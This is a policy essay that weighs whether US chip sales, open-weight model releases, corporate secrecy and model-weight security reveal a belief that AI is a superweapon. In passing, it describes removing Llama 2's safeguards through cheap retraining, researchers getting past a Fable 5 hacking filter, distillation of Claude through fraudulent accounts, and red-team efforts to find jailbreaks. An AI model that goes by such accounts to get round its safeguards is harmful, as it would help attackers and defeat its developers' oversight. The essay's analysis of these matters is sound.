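Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China, shows how weak the checks were. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore entity and a few weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a license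 because the company was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as evasive.

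Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. Officials who believed that chips could be used to build a superweapon would probably have waited for the investigation to finish.

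Poor enforcement of export controls is weaker evidence of what officials believe about AI than the chip sales are. Governments underfund many agencies whose work they consider vital, and Biden's officials, who worried more about AGI, ran the Bureau of Industry and Security on much the same budget.

### The case for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best ones at home. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Huang makes a similar case in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which lists three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to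 get more of them than any other country, and open models are important to America's freedom to innovate.

The argument for selling chips to China is that it will eventually make good chips whatever Washington does. If Chinese companies bought from Nvidia in the meantime, their engineers would write programs for Nvidia's software, Huawei would earn less to spend on research, and Nvidia would earn more. Washington could also still cut off the supply later.

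Someone who believes AI will be a superweapon could still support selling chips to China to slow its own chip industry, depending on when they expect AI to become decisive. Suppose sales give China 100 extra units of computing power a year for five years, but hold back its industry so much that it has 200 fewer units a year for the next five. Over the decade, the sales leave China with 500 fewer units. But if AI becomes decisive at the end of the fourth year, China will have had 400 extra units by then, and the shortage will come too late to matter.

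Cutting off sales later would not solve this problem, because the chips China already has would keep working. A decision-maker who believed AI was a superweapon and planned to stop sales just before it became decisive would also need to know when that would happen. The argument for keeping China dependent on US chips makes most sense if the competition will last for decades, as Ding expects, and if the country whose technology others adopt gains the most.

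Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in has also undercut the argument. Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that it refuses to buy.

### Bargaining, lobbying and money

Officials may never have relied much on the argument for dependence. Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to a deal over magnets made from rare earths, whose processing China dominates. American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need these magnets, and China had restricted exports of them that spring. Even someone who believed AI was a superweapon might have sold China some second-rate chips to keep American car and weapons factories running.

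The H200 decision is harder to explain that way. It came after Trump met Xi Jinping in the fall of 2025, when the two governments had already agreed to a truce over rare earths. Trump may have wanted to preserve the truce, but he was no longer facing an immediate shortage. In his announcement, he said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

Taxpayers benefit little, since the government's $600 million from one quarter would be less than 0.01 percent of a year's federal spending. And no share of the sale price could compensate a government that expected the buyer to use the chips to defeat it.

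Lobbying probably mattered more. According to AsiaOne, Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but his success is some evidence that the president was not convinced these chips could end US independence. A chip seller would have found it very hard to persuade a president who believed that.

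### Congress tries to stop the sales

Many members of Congress want stricter controls than Trump does, but in December 2025 Congress dropped a proposal from the annual defense bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. In July 2026 three new measures went into the Senate's version of the next defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

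The lobbying seems to have failed. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he consented on the day of Huang's testimony. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would stop China from buying some of the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

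Scott said of any advanced chips reaching China that "that door must be slammed shut", but the OVERWATCH Act would still allow H200 sales. It would mainly write into law a limit that Trump already observes. Legislators also give up less than a president when they restrict exports, since they do not have to negotiate with Xi and being tough on China is popular with voters. Republicans who defy Trump take a political risk, so the bills suggest real concern about China's progress in AI, but they are much weaker evidence that Congress expects a superweapon.

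### How much weight the sales deserve

The chip sales are better evidence about Trump than about the American government as a whole. Biden's officials tightened the controls for more than two years, which is weak evidence that some of them expected a decisive advantage from AI. Most members of Congress had no part in the decision to sell, and the Treasury and the National Security Council have since helped restrict China's access.

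Trump's policy has also changed direction twice, from restricting the H20 to licensing it and the H200, and then to closing the rental loophole. Trade talks, lobbying and a scandal explain the timing fairly well. Someone who firmly expected a superweapon would have had the same reason to withhold chips throughout. But the H20 and H200 decisions are not independent pieces of evidence, because the same president made both after hearing much the same arguments from the same people.

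In the invented example, a government that doesn't believe AI is a superweapon was six times as likely to sell chips to its rival as one that does. The real sales are weaker evidence, because Trump held back the best chips and was bargaining with a country that could stop American factories. If a non-believer would be three times as likely as a believer to make those sales, an observer who started with a 20 percent chance that Trump believes AI is a superweapon should lower it to about 8 percent.

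## Open-weight releases by American developers

A company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone with a copy, including a foreign army, can alter the model and run it in private. A government can stop selling chips to a rival if it regrets the sales, but a company cannot take back published weights. If a model were a superweapon, publishing its weights would give it to every rival at once, for free.

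Suppose that only one developer in a hundred would publish a model it believed to be a superweapon, while half would publish a model they thought was ordinary. An observer who saw a 20 percent chance that a developer believed its model was a superweapon should lower that estimate to about 0.5 percent after the developer releases it. Few other acts are such strong evidence of what a developer believes, but a release is strong evidence only about the published model.

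### From Llama to gpt-oss

Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. That July, Meta itself released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the public.

Meta's boldest release was Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta was not keeping a stronger model for its own products. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B matched a score that a closed model had reached only 71 days earlier.

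Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. He expected AI to stay so competitive that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best models (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He also thought keeping weights secret would not stop China from getting them, because spies could easily steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

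Before the release, Meta had 62 volunteers attempt hacking tasks with and without the model. It also asked small teams to plan fictional biological or chemical attacks, and experts judged the plans. Meta reported that the model gave no significant help in either case.

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then kept its main language models closed for almost six years. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The company released gpt-oss that August, saying it wanted people around the world to build on American models that reflected democratic values.

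OpenAI had postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests because, Altman said, weights can't be pulled back. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model, as an attacker would, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks that could help someone do harm. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had been selling since April, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open models. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights secret.

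These tests are good evidence that both companies worried about terrorists and criminals. Neither company tested whether its model could give a state a decisive advantage, and they had little reason to with models this weak.

### The leading models of late 2026

By the fall of 2026, Chinese companies had published more than 20 models that were better than the best Western open ones. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Meta and a startup called Reflection changed this in October. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert called the strongest American open model by quite some margin. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it released the model because it wanted everyone to have access to the best models. The company had given the model extra safety training, and said that the model met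 the thresholds for severe risks in Meta's own framework. It promised a full evaluation report later.

Amazon took the lead among American open-weight developers on December 1 with the release of Ergo. Amazon (2026) said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon also sells Ergo through its cloud business and offers a much faster version that runs on Amazon's own chips.

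By Raschka's measure, Ergo's overall score trailed the best closed models by about six months, but Amazon's own comparison shows that the gap depends heavily on the task.

| Test | Muse Spark Open | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 56.6 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 11.1 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test) | 1.2 | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
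| Terminal-Bench Science | 1.0 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 2.3 | 24.5 | 29.6 | 53.5 |

Ergo nearly matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE but scores less than half as much on each of the other tests. If AI becomes a superweapon by automating science and AI research, the last two tests are probably the most relevant, and the open models are far behind on both. Amazon listed no closed model of its own in the comparison. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it profits from closed models as well as open ones.

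### Why Meta closed its models, then reopened some

In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the industry's most advanced starting in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta held back its largest version. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

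Early in 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, citing safety (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). In August it released a small open model and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it announced a still stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, which made Muse Spark 1.2 its third best. Muse Spark Open followed a few days later, and Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training.

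Lambert rates Muse Wonder about equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 on FrontierSWE v2 according to Amazon, while Muse Spark Open scored 11.1. Meta was therefore probably withholding a far more capable model than the one it published.

Zuckerberg did not invent the safety explanation after his policy changed. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to publish a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly, as Fortune (2025) recalls. Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). (This binds him only loosely, because he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.)

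Commercial motives explain more of the pattern. Meta published its best model when it did not sell access to its models, and stopped after it began selling access. The license for Muse Spark Open requires any company with monthly revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before deploying the model in a product. This requirement protects Meta's income but would not deter a foreign army. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open releases partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

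Commercial and safety motives often lead to the same conduct. By October, Chinese companies had published models better than Muse Spark Open, so withholding it would have earned Meta less money and prevented less harm than before. The motives would be easier to tell apart if Meta withheld an old, unprofitable model because it had failed a safety test, or published its best model because it had passed one.

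### What Washington has done

Two administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy both left open models unrestricted. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Biden's Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. In January 2025 the department exempted published weights from its export controls on model weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks.

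Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It said that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it told agencies to support them while leaving developers to decide whether to release their models. The administration evidently expected the United States to gain from other countries' use of American AI, as Ding's theory would suggest. The NTIA treated its policy as provisional, which is easier to reconcile with an expectation that AI will eventually be a superweapon.

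The voluntary reviews that followed Executive Order 14409 also exempt open models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption matters only for open models strong enough to cross the order's secret threshold, since weaker ones would not be reviewed anyway. A review before release would be most useful for these stronger models, because nobody can withdraw an open model afterwards. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says that exempt models might still face review if their capabilities jumped, in which case the exemption changes little. Tech Policy Press published an argument that reviews should cover open models because their everyday use carries the same foreseeable risks as that of closed ones.

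The administration has taken a harder line on foreign open models. In July 2026 it seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts their trade with Americans (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means copying American models by training on their answers. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). A ban would have protected American companies' sales more than American security, because China would still have had the models.

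### The security objections

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a small version of Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this in China. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own. Three days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors.

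ChatBIT is good evidence that a rival's army will use freely available models, but not that it gained much from doing so. The researchers added only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount for the field, and nobody has shown that the army deployed the system.

A user with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open may therefore stop casual users but not a competent attacker. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were more realistic in this respect because OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards.

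### The replies

Zuckerberg argues that open systems become safer because more people can find and fix their flaws. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he points out that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used open models to patch its systems after a security incident. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but his reasoning applies less well to the weights themselves. Nobody can spot a mistake by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading source code, and a developer who corrects a model cannot correct the copies that others have downloaded.

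Another reply is that American restraint would leave the market to China. Lawfare recounts that the day after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published a model that anyone could run without permission. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so an American release probably wins users. But this reply depends on the contest being over customers, and someone who expected a superweapon would care much more about who built it first.

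Finally, developers argue that a release adds little risk when people can already get similar models elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 for judging open models by this marginal risk. This is sensible for a single release, but small additions can accumulate. If each release made attackers 5 percent more capable, 15 releases would make them about twice as capable, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little.

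### What a release reveals about belief

Ergo's release is strong evidence that Amazon does not think Ergo is a superweapon, but nobody had suspected that it was one. A release is evidence of what a developer expects from later models only to the extent that it would help a rival build them. Llama 3.1 could have helped Chinese developers in 2024, because it was probably better than any open Chinese model and they were free to study it and build on it. A developer that expected a decisive contest within a few years would have hesitated to give them that help. In December 2026 Raschka put the best Chinese open model about three months ahead of the best American one, so Ergo gives Chinese developers little that they lack. Recent American releases are therefore much weaker evidence of developers' expectations for later models than Llama 3.1 was.

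A developer may also publish models because it believes AI could become something like a superweapon and does not want anyone else to own it alone. Zuckerberg writes that one person with superintelligent hacking skills "could likely break into almost any technical system". He also thinks a self-improving AI might become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes giving many people superintelligence so that they can check each other. Altman made a similar proposal to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI stopped publishing its best models.

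Zuckerberg favors open weights and also supports controls on chip exports to China. These positions are consistent because he expects governments and companies with more computing power to get more out of the same model. If he is right, a country with a large lead in chips could keep much of its advantage even if its developers published their weights.

Zuckerberg's conduct only partly fits this philosophy. He says it is most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta does sell access to Muse Wonder, but it has not published the weights. Meta has also been trailing Anthropic and OpenAI, so it benefits from anything that makes their models less exclusive. If Meta overtook them and still published its best model's weights, that would be stronger evidence that Zuckerberg believes what he wrote.

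## What AI companies publish and what they keep secret

Most leading developers keep their best models' weights private and have become more secretive about how they build models. Hiding methods can protect revenue, so this secrecy alone is weak evidence of what developers believe. Whether they advertise what their models can do and sell access to anyone who will pay is better evidence. A company protecting trade secrets does both, but one that thought it had a superweapon would hide the model's abilities, and perhaps the model itself, and would turn foreign customers away.

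### How the leading developers stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its model GPT-3, 175 billion weights, and listed the main sources of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding these details, along with its hardware and training method, because of both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that safety would matter more later. He also thought that publishing models would be a bad idea if AI was going to become extremely powerful. His view was close to the superweapon view, yet he attributed OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 mainly to competition.

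Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers had described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's business.

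A six-month delay suits a company that wants to launch a product before competitors copy the idea, but a company guarding a superweapon would have little reason to publish even after six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research that made Google's models look weak. A company hiding a superweapon would be glad for rivals to underestimate its models, so this looks more like concern for Google's reputation.

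### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, OpenAI's fell by 14 points and Anthropic's fell by 5.

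These numbers probably exaggerate the decline, because the index's criteria became stricter in 2025. But companies also became less cooperative. Only 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the same 24 tests, all about training, to 41 releases of open models, which avoids the problem of changing criteria. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 releases it compared with their predecessors, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. These developers gave everyone the finished model, so they can hardly have hidden their training data to keep a weapon from a rival. The risk of lawsuits is a likelier reason. Anthropic settled one copyright case over its training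 data for $1.5 billion.

Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI also scored nothing on the index for basic information about their models, such as size and design. A competitor who knows a model's size can estimate what it costs to run, and therefore how far its owner could cut prices. Yet Wan and colleagues find that companies tend to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, although often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. One would expect this from companies protecting trade secrets, and nearly the opposite from companies hiding a superweapon. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that companies disclose more when their customers want them to.

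### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this text and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

The competitive risk comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which is of little use for training. The reasoning may run to thousands of words and show every step, so a competitor who can see it can train on a worked solution without paying for the research that made the original model good at mathematics. Distillation is uncontroversial when developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

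In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, computer vision |
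| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |

Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. It also claimed that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported these claims. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee the same month, according to Just Security.

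Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical data about the accounts, but outsiders cannot check that data. It also used the accusations to argue for chip export controls, saying that Chinese progress depends partly on American models and that distilling them at this scale takes advanced chips.

Anthropic said it wanted to stop distillation for security reasons, because Chinese developers could pass the copied abilities to their country's army and intelligence services. But it responded like a company protecting a product, by improving its detection of suspicious accounts and sharing information with other developers. It had just learned that its ban on Chinese customers was easy to evade, and less than four months later it released a much stronger model to the public.

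### The restricted release of Mythos

Companies routinely say nothing about a model while they test it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. The public had already learned of it from a draft blog post that leaked through a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

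Unusually, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but declined to sell it to most customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. It gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and others, along with more than 40 organizations that maintain critical software.

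| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| April 7 | About 50 organizations receive Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, and existing partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both new models after the government's order about foreign nationals |
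| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, after some American organizations have regained Mythos 5 |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to advanced hacking abilities |
| November | The public gets Fable 5.2, and vetted organizations get Mythos 5.2 |

Fable 5 had separate AI systems checking for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, and passed those requests to a weaker model. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one. The work may have been nearly finished on June 2, but Anthropic evidently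 also wanted to sell the model quickly, since it admitted making the safeguards too broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got past a safeguard and had Fable 5 identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

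#### What the restriction cost

Anthropic's announcements don't include a figure for the revenue it gave up in the nine weeks between announcing Mythos and releasing Fable 5. The company promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million for input and $50 for output.

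The loss was probably much smaller than the revenue Mythos could have brought in. Customers who could not buy it could still buy Anthropic's next best model, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In June it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks unless it had the capacity to continue. Suppose an hour on a group of chips would have earned $15 running Mythos and $10 running an older model. The restriction then cost $5 an hour, and the publicity may have made up for some of that.

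Anthropic gave up revenue more clearly by refusing Chinese customers. Citing national security, it does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

#### Mythos and the superweapon view

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which resembles the language of the superweapon view. But a company that thought Mythos was a superweapon would not have given it to Google, a direct competitor, or to organizations in more than 15 countries. It also would not have published more than 200 pages about the model's abilities and behavior. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to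 twelve months, so it was giving defenders a head start and did not expect to keep the ability for itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low and concluded that the model had not sped up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A model that had done so would have been much closer to Aschenbrenner's automated researchers. Anthropic published this conclusion despite being less confident in it than it had been for any earlier model.

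OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

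OpenAI described GPT-2's design and size but withheld its weights, while Anthropic has never published Mythos's weights, size or design. OpenAI was not yet selling language models, so withholding the weights lost it almost no revenue. Anthropic can still withdraw Mythos, whereas OpenAI can no longer withdraw GPT-2. Anthropic also had much better evidence of danger, since programmers had to fix the flaws Mythos found. Both companies wanted to give others time to prepare, and both eventually gave the public some version of the model.

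### Which pattern each company shows

Google fits the trade-secrecy pattern most closely. It delays papers that might help competitors and sells its models widely. Meta also hides its training data and sells its best model, although it gives away weaker ones.

OpenAI mostly fits the same pattern. It keeps its methods and its models' full reasoning secret while selling to the public around the world. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricts its specialized hacking model to vetted users. This suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, considers hacking ability dangerous.

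Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It hides its methods as thoroughly as the others do, and DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Its refusal to serve Chinese customers is what the superweapon view predicts, and is more credible than a speech because it costs the company revenue. But when the government ordered it to cut off all foreigners, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This conduct fits a company that fears both misuse of AI and Chinese leadership in AI, but does not think its current models would let their owner dominate everyone else.

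These companies can't easily keep their methods from competitors, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for another startup about six months later. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so researchers' freedom to leave is weak evidence of what the companies want. The companies have more control over who learns a secret. In 2024, Situational Awareness claimed that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview but let its technical employees read them, whereas General Groves had most Manhattan Project workers told only what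 their own jobs required.

Selling access, like publishing weights, is much weaker evidence of what a company expects from later models, because it might be selling today's models to pay for a future superweapon. Such a company would be tempted to keep its strongest model for its own researchers, especially once that model could speed up their work. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos 15 weeks before the public release of Fable 5, and Anthropic cited hacking as the reason for the delay. Much longer delays, for models with no special skill at hacking or biology, would be better evidence that a company expected a decisive advantage.

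## How well AI companies protect model weights

A company whose leaders believed that AI was becoming a superweapon would want to protect its model weights from the world's most capable spies. RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this level of protection was not yet possible.

### What a thief would get

Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. According to RAND, OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million to train GPT-4, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief with a copy could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what the model cost to train. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

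A country that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. With a tenth as many chips as the United States, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. It would also lack the methods for building the next model. For this reason, Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China. It warned instead about the theft of a model that could do AI research, because the thief could use that model to develop its successor.

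AI companies' methods are harder to guard than their model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people ever need to copy them. A company might be able to protect its weights even if it can't protect its methods, so weight security is a fairer test of how hard it is trying to prevent theft.

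### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures, added to those of lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, access limits |
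| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that shield the weights while using them, four layers |
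| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A company can reach the lower levels mostly with existing products and good habits. SL4 requires giving up much more productivity and convenience, and SL5 may require new kinds of data centers. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

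They also argued about limits on how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy them. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a company's own researchers. Selling a model widely makes its weights harder to protect, because a service with millions of customers might need 10 million tokens a second. If the service ran from one site, a connection that fast could leak the weights in 14 hours.

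### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is working out how companies could reach the top level. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend.

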